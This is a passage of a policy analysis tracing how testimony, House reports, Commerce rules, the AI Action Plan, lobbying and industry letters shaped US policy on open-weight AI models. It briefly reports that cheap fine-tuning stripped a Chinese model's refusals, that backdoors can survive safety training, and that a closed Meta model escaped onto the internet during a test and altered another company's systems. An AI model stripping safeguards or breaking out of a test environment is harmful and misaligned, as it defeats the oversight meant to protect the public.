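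The draft's effect on open models will probably depend more on its rules for frontier developers, especially on another defined term, "material modification". When someone other than the developer modifies an open-weight model, a bill must specify whether that person takes on the developer's duties or the original publisher remains responsible. Russell left much the same question open in 2023.

Two other parts of the draft match testimony about open models more closely. FedScoop reports that the draft would write the National AI Research Resource into law. Delangue supported that program in 2023, and Tim Fist asked in 2025 that it host American open models. Their testimony may have helped keep the program on members' minds, but the plan already existed and the draft could have included it without them.

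Adam Thierer asked in 2025 for a national framework to override or pause state AI rules. The draft could override several state laws on AI developers, including three aimed at frontier developers, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper. This matches Thierer's request, but many others asked for the same thing.

A few parts of the draft are known to come directly from other legislation. DLA Piper found that the draft includes provisions from several bipartisan bills. Its text on CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, comes from the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026. Testimony might have influenced that earlier bill, but showing this would require starting with the bill's first version and the hearings that preceded it.

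In July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill also drawn from the larger draft. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. Witnesses had been asking for audits since 2023, when Rumman Chowdhury urged the House Science Committee to support independent ones. Such requests may have influenced the FRONTIER Act, but its sponsors could take the wording from a draft that was already public.

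## From testimony to committee reports and agency rules

A committee can cite testimony in a report months after the hearing, even if the testimony changed no bill. An agency may also receive the same argument, often from the same person, in comments on one of its own decisions.

Most committee reports accompany a bill, but investigative reports usually don't, so their recommendations aren't binding. A member of Congress can still turn those recommendations into a bill or press an agency to adopt them.

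### The November 2026 report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, Republicans Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chair of the select committee on China, published "Beijing's AI Playbook". It has 50 pages and a classified annex. They wanted to know why American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they also asked whether US policy was forcing companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

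Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar announced their joint investigation on April 29, thirteen days after Yusuf Mahmood and Kyle Chan testified to Moolenaar's committee. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) lists unauthorized distillation, Mahmood's main subject, among the reasons. A more recent prompt came the week before the announcement, when, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*, the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation.

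Moolenaar's staff had also been working on distillation before the April hearing. On the day of the hearing, the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) announced an earlier report on the subject. The staff may have read the witnesses' prepared statements in advance, but they must have written most of that report without them.

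The evidence is slightly better for Airbnb. Chan told the select committee on April 16 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Later that month, the chairmen sent their first letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Chan's testimony could have prompted the letter to Airbnb, but he was repeating what Airbnb's chief executive had said, so the staff could have learned it without him.

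#### Where the evidence came from

In their foreword, the chairmen list as sources their document requests to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, along with the companies' briefings and written answers. They also held classified briefings, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and met agencies, industry representatives and academics at closed-door roundtables. The House Homeland Security Committee also cites published research as a source, including a September 2026 advisory from three federal agencies. The foreword's list does not include hearings.

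*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen did draw on hearings. Both accounts could be right if staff used testimony as background. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the sources for many of the main claims in roughly the first 20 pages, none of which is testimony. Influence is even harder to trace through the roundtables, where an expert could repeat a prepared statement almost word for word without leaving a public record.

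The table sets the five findings beside the testimony they most resemble.

| Finding | Evidence behind it | Nearest testimony |
|---|---|---|
| American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of the use is hard to track | Company records; Chinese models' 41 percent share of a year's downloads on the leading hosting site | Chan, April 2026: Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads |
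| Companies choose them for cost, customization and near-frontier performance, and have no competitive American open-weight alternative | A ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models | Cable, June 2026: companies used Chinese models because they performed best |
| Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply training data | The agencies' September advisory; a Forbes article | Mahmood, April 2026: Chinese AI was "largely founded on" distillation |
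| China publishes weights deliberately, to make other countries dependent | Chinese government policy; writing by researchers at a state academy; state funding | Chilson, June 2026, gave a different reason: Chinese companies had no alternative |
| The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of them | Tests of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu; research on insecure code | Fist, April 2025, and Mahmood: backdoors can survive safety training |

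The second and third findings most resemble the witnesses' testimony, and Jack Cable had testified to a subcommittee of Garbarino's committee. But the chairmen had stronger evidence for several of their claims than the witnesses did, so the findings may resemble the testimony only because both groups were looking at the same market.

#### What the companies disclosed

Document requests produced details that an outside witness could not have supplied. According to Bot Mutiny, Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on computers in the United States. One is an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out.

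DoorDash told the committees that it had put 25 families of Chinese models to "non-trivial" use. It set the threshold at $5,000 in computing and serving costs, which is low for a company of its size, so the count of 25 is weak evidence of how much DoorDash relies on them. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer. DoorDash thought that replacing one model that was part of a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

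That answer fits badly with the chairmen's main comparison. They warn that Chinese AI could repeat the history of Huawei and ZTE, whose telecoms equipment became so common that Congress funded a $5 billion program to remove it. Replacing a downloaded model sounds much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of cell towers, at least for DoorDash. The chairmen's stronger point is that a model is harder to find than cell tower equipment, since people can rename it, alter it and build it into other products. Anysphere's customers, for example, had no easy way to know what Composer 2 was built on.

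The committees' evidence of wider use is less certain. Uren (2026), in *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models*, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different AI models. In August, 60 percent of the American traffic it handled went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The chairmen warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because companies can run them privately. The data could also overstate these models' share of the whole market, because people use OpenRouter partly to shop around between models, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic do not appear in its figures.

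#### Distillation and stripped safeguards

In the September advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run large distillation campaigns, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Helen Toner had asked for this kind of investigation in April, to find out whether the companies were coordinating. The agencies answered only part of her question, because a government can know about a practice without organizing it.

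It also doesn't show how much of China's progress came from distillation. A count of fraudulent accounts shows that companies took a lot of material, but not how good their models would have been without it. In the second half of their finding, the chairmen cite a Forbes figure that Chinese labs pay American data-labeling companies roughly $500 million a year for training data, though they do not present it as confirmed. If the figure is right, Chinese developers were buying a good deal of training data from American companies as well as taking material through fraudulent accounts.

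The fifth finding has the most worrying evidence. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, made the GLM-5.2 model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. In September an American developer reported that a newer Zhipu model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates had implied that an open model would take six months to a year to match Mythos Preview. The chairmen also report that spending an estimated $4,400 was enough to reduce the share of harmful requests Zhipu's model refused from about 95 percent to 3 to 6 percent.

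They also describe a case of misuse in South Korea, where an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Most of this evidence concerns open weights in general, so it would apply to an American model too. Dario Amodei warned senators in 2023 about people repurposing powerful open-source models, whoever made them. Anyone who could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for $4,400 could probably do much the same to an equally capable American one.

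### What the chairmen recommended

This is awkward for the chairmen, because their first group of recommendations is to build American open-weight models. They made 12 recommendations in all, under five headings:

- **Build the American alternative.** The government would support an American open-weight initiative. The chairmen also want it to give developers access to federal computers, and they want agencies to use the resulting models.
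- **Know what is running.** Companies and agencies would need better ways to tell which models their products contain. Two of the proposed tools are a standard for tracing a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the AI components in a product much as a label lists ingredients.
- **Share threat information and strengthen defenses.** This is the longest group, at about five pages.
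- **Impose costs on illicit extraction.** The target here is unauthorized distillation.
- **Set durable rules and work with allies.**

The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. H.R. 10152 addressed some of the same issues in August, so in this case the bill came before the committee report.

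Several proposals resemble requests from earlier witnesses. Tim Fist wanted the National AI Research Resource to host American open models, Cable wanted federal funding for them, and Mahmood wanted the government to share intelligence about distillation with companies. The proposals are also fairly obvious responses to the problems the chairmen describe. Nvidia's July industry letter also included a request for better access to computing power.

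The chairmen addressed President Trump as well as Congress. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story, reports that they made their appeal hours after he returned from talks with Xi Jinping, where he took a notably warm tone towards China. That timing may limit what he agrees to. A president can give start-ups time on government computers without much objection from Congress or Beijing, but a ban on Chinese models would be harder to win while relations with China are improving.

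Early reactions were mostly about the shortage of American models. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that the report was important because it explained the risks of not competing seriously in cheap open models. Uren agreed that the United States should start its own open-weight industry "instead of just throwing sand in the gears" of China's. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Outsiders can't check the classified annex, and Bot Mutiny said it had not independently verified the security assessments.

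### The 2024 House task force

An earlier House report expressed much less alarm. In December 2024 a bipartisan task force on AI, with 12 members from each party, published a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations on subjects from farming to national security. In the chapter on open and closed systems, the task force found that open models encourage innovation and competition, and that there was limited evidence for restricting them. It recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks.

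The task force's co-chairs were Jay Obernolte, who later helped write the Great American AI Act, and Ted Lieu. Lieu had questioned Clement Delangue about open models in June 2023, but he already generally supported open source, so Delangue's testimony probably didn't win him over. The Commerce Department had also published a similar conclusion about open weights five months before the task force did.

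The two House reports are more compatible than their tone suggests. The task force mainly asked whether American developers should be free to publish weights, while Garbarino and Moolenaar asked whether American companies should depend on weights from China. A member could consistently support publication at home and a ban on Qwen in federal agencies. Timing also matters, because the task force finished a month before DeepSeek published R1, when the best-known open models were still American.

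### How an argument reaches an agency

Agencies have no general duty to read congressional testimony. When an agency proposes a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act usually requires it to publish the proposal, invite comments and consider them. If the agency ignores a serious objection in those comments, a court may strike down the rule. An objection made at a hearing gets this protection only if someone also files it as a comment. Members of Congress can still press an agency on a witness's behalf by writing to it or questioning its officials.

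So a witness who wants an agency to answer has a good reason to send it a comment as well as testifying to Congress. Neil Chilson sent Commerce a comment on open weights in March 2024, then cited it in his prepared statement for the June 2026 House hearing. None of the statement's 26 endnotes cites testimony from an earlier hearing, though one cites an article Chilson had just written with Adam Thierer, who had testified about DeepSeek the year before.

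Someone tracing influence could easily mistake Chilson's comment and his testimony for two independent sources. They could also compare the testimony with Commerce's 2024 report and wrongly credit the hearing with shaping the report, which came out two years earlier.

The legal duty to consider public comments has had less effect on open-weight policy than one might expect, because none of the four main executive decisions from 2024 to 2026 began as a proposed rule open to comment. They were a report to the president, an export control that took effect under a special procedure, a policy plan and a program that the government has kept secret.

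### The Commerce Department's inquiry

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order used that term for powerful, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping someone design a biological weapon. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. One came from Hugging Face, whose chief executive had testified in June 2023.

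NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the release of weights, monitor the risks and prepare to act on them, or accept or promote openness. In July, NTIA (2024) recommended the second option, with no restrictions on the weights of models then available. It thought open weights made AI more useful to small companies, researchers and nonprofits.

NTIA held back mainly because it lacked evidence. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as calling it "extremely difficult" to quantify the marginal risks and benefits of publication, even for someone who could predict a model's performance perfectly. NTIA also admitted that its analysis offered "relatively little insight" into future models. It therefore advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and then act on it.

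NTIA also wanted to keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later. Nobody can recall published weights, so officials would have to identify the danger in a new model before its release, but Commerce's inquiry gave them no power to demand early access.

NTIA's decision was close to what Delangue and Yann LeCun had wanted, and far from Yoshua Bengio's plan to restrict the most capable models to license holders. But NTIA described its evidence as the 332 comments it received and its own meetings with interested groups. The arguments for openness in those comments were similar to those in testimony, and NTIA more likely drew on the comments because it had asked for them.

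### The export rule that exempted published weights

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the "AI diffusion" rule. Most of it dealt with exports of advanced chips, but it also put the weights of some AI models under export control for the first time. The weight controls covered closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than any open model was then known to have used. A company would generally need a license to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in closely allied countries.

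The rule exempted published weights, however powerful the model. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since controlling them would achieve little when foreigners could download something better. As a result, a developer might have needed a license to store its weights in a foreign data center but not to publish them.

Commerce's explanation was that, for now, the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. NTIA, which is part of Commerce, had reached a similar conclusion six months earlier. The control on closed weights also fits Amodei's 2023 warning about theft, but officials hardly needed his testimony to recognize that risk.

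There is also a practical argument for the exemption, since an export control on weights is of little use once anyone can download them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that the controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Agencies must usually take comments before a rule takes effect, but export controls are largely exempt. Commerce issued this rule as an interim final rule and invited comments afterward. Most companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners.

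Executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave testified to the Senate Commerce Committee five days before the announcement, but their testimony came too late to cause the decision to rescind the rule. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, said at the same hearing that Trump already planned to rescind it. The executives may have helped bring about that plan in private.

### The AI Action Plan

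In July 2025, the Trump administration moved federal policy from tolerating open weights to promoting them. Its AI Action Plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers but told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. It called for better access to computing power for start-ups and academics and for more work on the National AI Research Resource. It also gave NTIA the new job of bringing people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

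According to Quartz, the White House values open models partly because start-ups need flexibility and companies can't always send sensitive data to the seller of a closed model. In the plan, the White House also said that researchers depend on open models, which could become the standard in some industries and in academic research worldwide. It therefore wanted the leading open models to be based on American values.

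Witnesses had already made all of these arguments, which make up most of the plan's section on open models. LeCun told senators in 2023 that a shared model would become an industry standard. Shahin Farshchi told the House the same year that companies could keep their data private by running a model themselves. Delangue and Fist both supported the National AI Research Resource, and Thierer emphasized American values and open models in his April 2025 statement.

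But the section doesn't cite any of the testimony, and the White House had a much larger source of arguments. It had asked the public what the plan should contain and received more than 10,000 comments, some from organizations that had also sent witnesses to Congress. With that many comments, almost any sentence in the plan will match something that somebody requested.

The plan was a statement of policy, so agencies or Congress would have to carry out most of it. Sixteen months later, Garbarino and Moolenaar found that the United States still had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance companies wanted.

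### A review program with no published rules

The administration's most recent decision about open weights was to set up a voluntary program in summer 2026 for reviewing certain AI models before release. This decision is also the hardest to examine, because the White House has not published the framework. Bot Mutiny reported that when the Protect Democracy Project sued for records about the program, the government withheld all 30 it found, totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page framework dated July 31.

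MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the program apparently leaves out open-weight models, both Chinese and American, and attributes the exclusion partly to an industry campaign. Axios's account differs slightly. It reported that the framework disclaims any restriction on open models after their release, which would still let the government ask to test them beforehand. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate or whether the officials who wrote it relied on testimony.

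MacCarthy thinks it is a mistake. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test because of a contractor's error and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why the newer model should face less testing merely because Meta is giving it away. This is a strong argument, since an open model's developer gets only one chance to find such a problem.

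He is less convincing on what a review would achieve. Critics object that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning. That is true, but a closed model's developer can cut off their access. A better reply would be that reviewers can remove an open model's safeguards before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

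MacCarthy would ban models that fail safety tests. He concedes that US law can't easily reach offshore computers, but thinks it could reach Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies, which would keep a banned model from most ordinary users. That would probably work for a hospital or a bank, but it may not stop a skilled attacker, who needs only one copy and somewhere to run it. To address this, MacCarthy proposes cooperation with China, which he thinks would be easier to get if the United States required safety tests for any model sold in the US, open or closed.

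Meanwhile, agencies have started to restrict particular Chinese models. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had proposed a wider ban in June 2025, covering Chinese and Russian models throughout the government, but the department acted without waiting for his bill. A month after the department's order, Garbarino and Moolenaar recommended barring Chinese models from federal systems, which would extend the DeepSeek ban.

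In November Reuters reported that the administration was also considering making private companies disclose publicly when they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage the practice without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. If an agency proposes the requirement as an ordinary rule, it will have to take comments and consider them before finalizing the rule. Airbnb, DoorDash and anyone who has testified about Chinese models will be able to submit their arguments then.

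## Model releases, lobbying and open letters

In July 2026 a new Chinese model set off an argument in Washington about whether to ban models like it. Most of the argument happened in private meetings, social media posts and open letters, which reached officials and members of Congress sooner than a hearing could have. What legislators did that summer and autumn may therefore reflect these influences as well as testimony.

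### Kimi K3 and the debate over a ban

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July and published its weights on July 27. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion weights. The Atlantic Council, quoted in Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*, ranked it fourth in the world on a broad index of ability, behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Kimi K3 was cheap, but it did much worse on the British and American governments' assessment of hacking ability.

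On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered four milder measures in 2025:

- putting Chinese AI companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a license;
- publishing a security advisory to discourage companies from using Chinese models;
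- letting American companies host these models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- using Commerce's powers over supply chains to write rules against them.

Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation had stopped all four. By July 2026, some of those colleagues had left, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and officials focused on national security had become more vocal.

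That week Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, condemned covert distillation as the administration accused Moonshot of copying Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. But Kratsios also said legitimate distillation played "a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The administration was trying to punish Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general.

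All of this happened before anyone could download K3's weights. A strong release can get officials' attention faster than a witness, partly because people can try the model instead of relying on a forecast. But the same release can be used to support different policies. Some people saw K3 as a reason to ban Chinese models, and others as a reason to build American ones. Members of Congress also can't question a release as they can a witness. Moonshot did not disclose which chips it had used to train K3, and a committee concerned about export controls would obviously have asked.

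### What OpenAI and Anthropic told policymakers

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Dario Amodei argued, much as he had in his 2023 testimony, that developers lose control of the weights they publish. OpenAI said it supported open source within a national framework, but had not explained how that would work. It also warned against distillation.

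It is unclear how hard OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for a ban. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open-source models. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

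Anthropic has said it never sought a ban on open-weight models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese ones. These accounts could all be true, since a company can ask for limits on Chinese models without asking for a ban on open weights, and its allies can approach officials without its president taking part.

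In private meetings, a company can discuss an unreleased model or a security flaw that it could not safely describe in public. Sam Altman, for example, was due to meet lawmakers and White House officials about OpenAI's upcoming models. But these meetings usually have no transcript, so outsiders can't check what a company asked for, and its competitors can't reply.

### The industry letter of July 24

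On July 24, Nvidia published the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". An early version had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32, including OpenAI. By August 3 the letter had more than 270, according to Microsoft's count in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

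Many of the companies that supplied witnesses to Congress also signed the open letter with Nvidia. By August, the letter's longer list of signatories included Google and Amazon. Of the six AI companies that had supplied witnesses to the eight hearings counted earlier, only Anthropic did not sign. AMD, CoreWeave and Corridor, whose executives had also testified, signed the letter, as did DoorDash, which Garbarino and Moolenaar later named in their report on Chinese models.

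The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and let customers control their own data. They admitted "real and distinct risks", including that developers lose control of published weights, but said cyber defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to deal with unlawful copying through targeted laws, without restricting distillation in general.

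The letter did not define "premature" or mention China. A company could therefore sign it and still support a ban on Kimi K3 or mandatory tests for future models. This may explain how OpenAI could sign while warning policymakers about open-weight models.

The letter's advantages over a hearing were speed and numbers. Nvidia published it little more than a week after K3 appeared, and within ten days it had about nine times as many signatories as the eight hearings had witnesses. But signing takes much less effort than testifying, and members of Congress could not ask the signatories what they meant by "premature". The signatories also did not have to make even the limited financial disclosures required of House witnesses.

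Nvidia published a second letter on July 27, this time about cybersecurity. It also started an alliance for open security tools, which grew from a few members to more than 230, according to The Decoder.

The campaign may have worked. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that senior officials, including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. In August, Kyle Chan told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models".

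The Times' report, which drew on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials, is better evidence of influence than similar wording in a letter and a policy, but other explanations are plausible. Officials had stopped similar measures in 2025, before the letter. China's leader, Xi Jinping, was also due to visit in September, and industry officials didn't expect tough measures before then.

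### How members of Congress reacted

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Democratic Senators Mark Warner and Adam Schiff on July 28. Warner said afterwards that Huang had made a compelling argument. With models like Kimi out and more American companies moving to open source, Warner was not sure this was "a genie we can put back in the bottle", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026).

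In September 2023, after hearing Yann LeCun testify, Warner said he was undecided between open and closed models. He publicly attributed his 2026 view to what companies had released and adopted, and to Huang's argument. The 2023 hearing may have helped him understand the issue, but he did not cite it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Huang would not spare even an hour for public questioning, according to The Straits Times. She had invited him to appear publicly before the Senate Banking Committee in June, and he had not agreed.

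Warner and Schiff joined three other Democratic senators in writing to six senior officials six days after meeting Huang. In the letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), the senators argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models encouraged companies to adopt Chinese open-weight ones. Their main example was a Commerce Department order of June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models for everyone, and Commerce did not fully lift the controls until June 30.

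They also mentioned that the victim of OpenAI's break-in had needed a Chinese model to investigate it. They sent the administration nine questions, including whether its actions could encourage the use of Chinese models, and asked it to work with Congress on a public framework for testing frontier models.

The Commerce order and the break-in are more likely than Huang to have prompted this letter, although two of its five signatories had just met him. The senators cited recent events but no testimony. Their main complaint was about the government's treatment of closed American models, and they didn't ask for any protection for open weights.

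Representative Gabe Evans's draft of the Open-Source AI Leadership Act was public in June, before K3 and the industry letter, so neither can have given him the idea. They may have sped up the bill in August, but the subcommittee's chairman had already promised to move quickly. Garbarino and Moolenaar had also begun their investigation of Chinese models earlier, in April. K3 seems to have had more effect on the administration's deliberations and senators' public statements than on the origins of the bill or the investigation.

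### What the companies spent on lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must file quarterly reports on their spending, the issues they raised and the chambers and agencies they contacted. They don't have to report which members of Congress they met or what they asked for.

The table combines spending figures from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) with the August list of signatories.

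| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 | Signed the industry letter by August |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million | Yes |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $5.3 million | Yes, as Google |
| Microsoft | About $3 million | Yes |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | No |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Yes |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Yes |

The five signatories spent more than eight times as much on lobbying as Anthropic, but much of that money had nothing to do with open weights. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Meta's lobbyists focused on child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy, among other issues. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met lawmakers in both chambers and officials from the White House, Commerce and the Treasury. Axios also gives lower totals for Google ($3.57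 million) and Microsoft ($2.69 million), so the overall amounts depend on how spending is counted.

The wider totals also do not isolate lobbying on open weights. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 lobbyists who worked on AI issues that year, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, but its definition of AI issues includes data centers and self-driving vehicles.

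Spending rose again in the third quarter of 2026, when the ban on Chinese models was under discussion. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, whereas Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million. The two organizations evidently counted differently, so their figures do not form a single trend. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

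Companies can pay lobbyists to make their case again whenever a bill changes, whereas a witness may get five minutes to answer a member's questions. The six companies in the table paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, about three for every five members of Congress. Thirty-one of these lobbyists worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies, so some firms had clients on both sides of the argument over open models.

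Campaign money is even harder to connect to a position on open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and several technology executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The donors included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm signed the July letter, and Anthropic, which did not. The total therefore shows how much the donors cared about AI policy in general, but not which side of this dispute had more money.

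### December's appeal and Huang's closed session

Companies were still pressing lawmakers at the end of the year. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on December 2 that the Business Software Alliance had cited benefits across many industries, including lower AI costs. The alliance's chief executive had argued in August that the real question was whether organizations could keep choosing between open and closed models (Espinel, 2026).

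OpenAI and Microsoft are both members of the Business Software Alliance, according to MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'*. A trade group can present one position on behalf of many companies, which is convenient for members of Congress. But outsiders can't tell from the alliance's call for preemption whether OpenAI and Microsoft wanted the same thing, or who had to compromise.

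Huang spent December 1 in a closed session with members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China, which was very different from his July visits. He was under oath (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath*, 2026). Members questioned him for 12 hours, mainly about export controls and his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny over Nvidia's chips (Associated Press, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026).

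Huang also defended open models at the session. He told members that researchers could use them to evaluate AI safety and that start-ups could build businesses on them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* (2026). He said Americans should be free to use both open and closed models that had passed rigorous evaluation, had appropriate safeguards and complied with American law. This went further than the July letter, whose signatories supported evaluation but did not make it a condition of use.

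A closed interview can involve far more questioning than a public hearing, but the public sees much less of it. CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026) reproduced his prepared remarks, while press accounts of the questioning relied largely on what members said afterwards. Moolenaar, whose report eleven days earlier had recommended building American open models, said Huang's national security credibility had "taken a serious hit". That could make Huang a less effective advocate for open models, even with a chairman who agrees with part of his case.

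Huang also met separately with the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, which angered the committee's Republican chairman, CBS News reported in *Nvidia's Huang meets with top Democrat on House Intelligence Committee* (2026). At a hearing, both parties would have heard the same answers. EconoTimes reported that the Senate Banking Committee scheduled a public hearing on export controls for December 3, with Huang as the only witness.

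### Why an interest does not refute an argument

Nearly every company in this debate stood to gain from the policies it wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their money from closed models, and limits on cheap open models would reduce their competition. Both were also planning to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

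Nvidia could gain if cheaper models left customers with more money to spend on chips. Cloud companies can rent computers to customers who want to run open models, and the software companies in Espinel's alliance benefit when model developers compete on price. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and was mostly about money and market power.

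But some companies have interests on both sides. Microsoft and Google sell closed models as well as cloud computing, and Google was already a large investor in Anthropic in 2023. Nvidia would not necessarily gain from every Chinese model, because Alibaba and Huawei had adapted their own chips to run Kimi K3.

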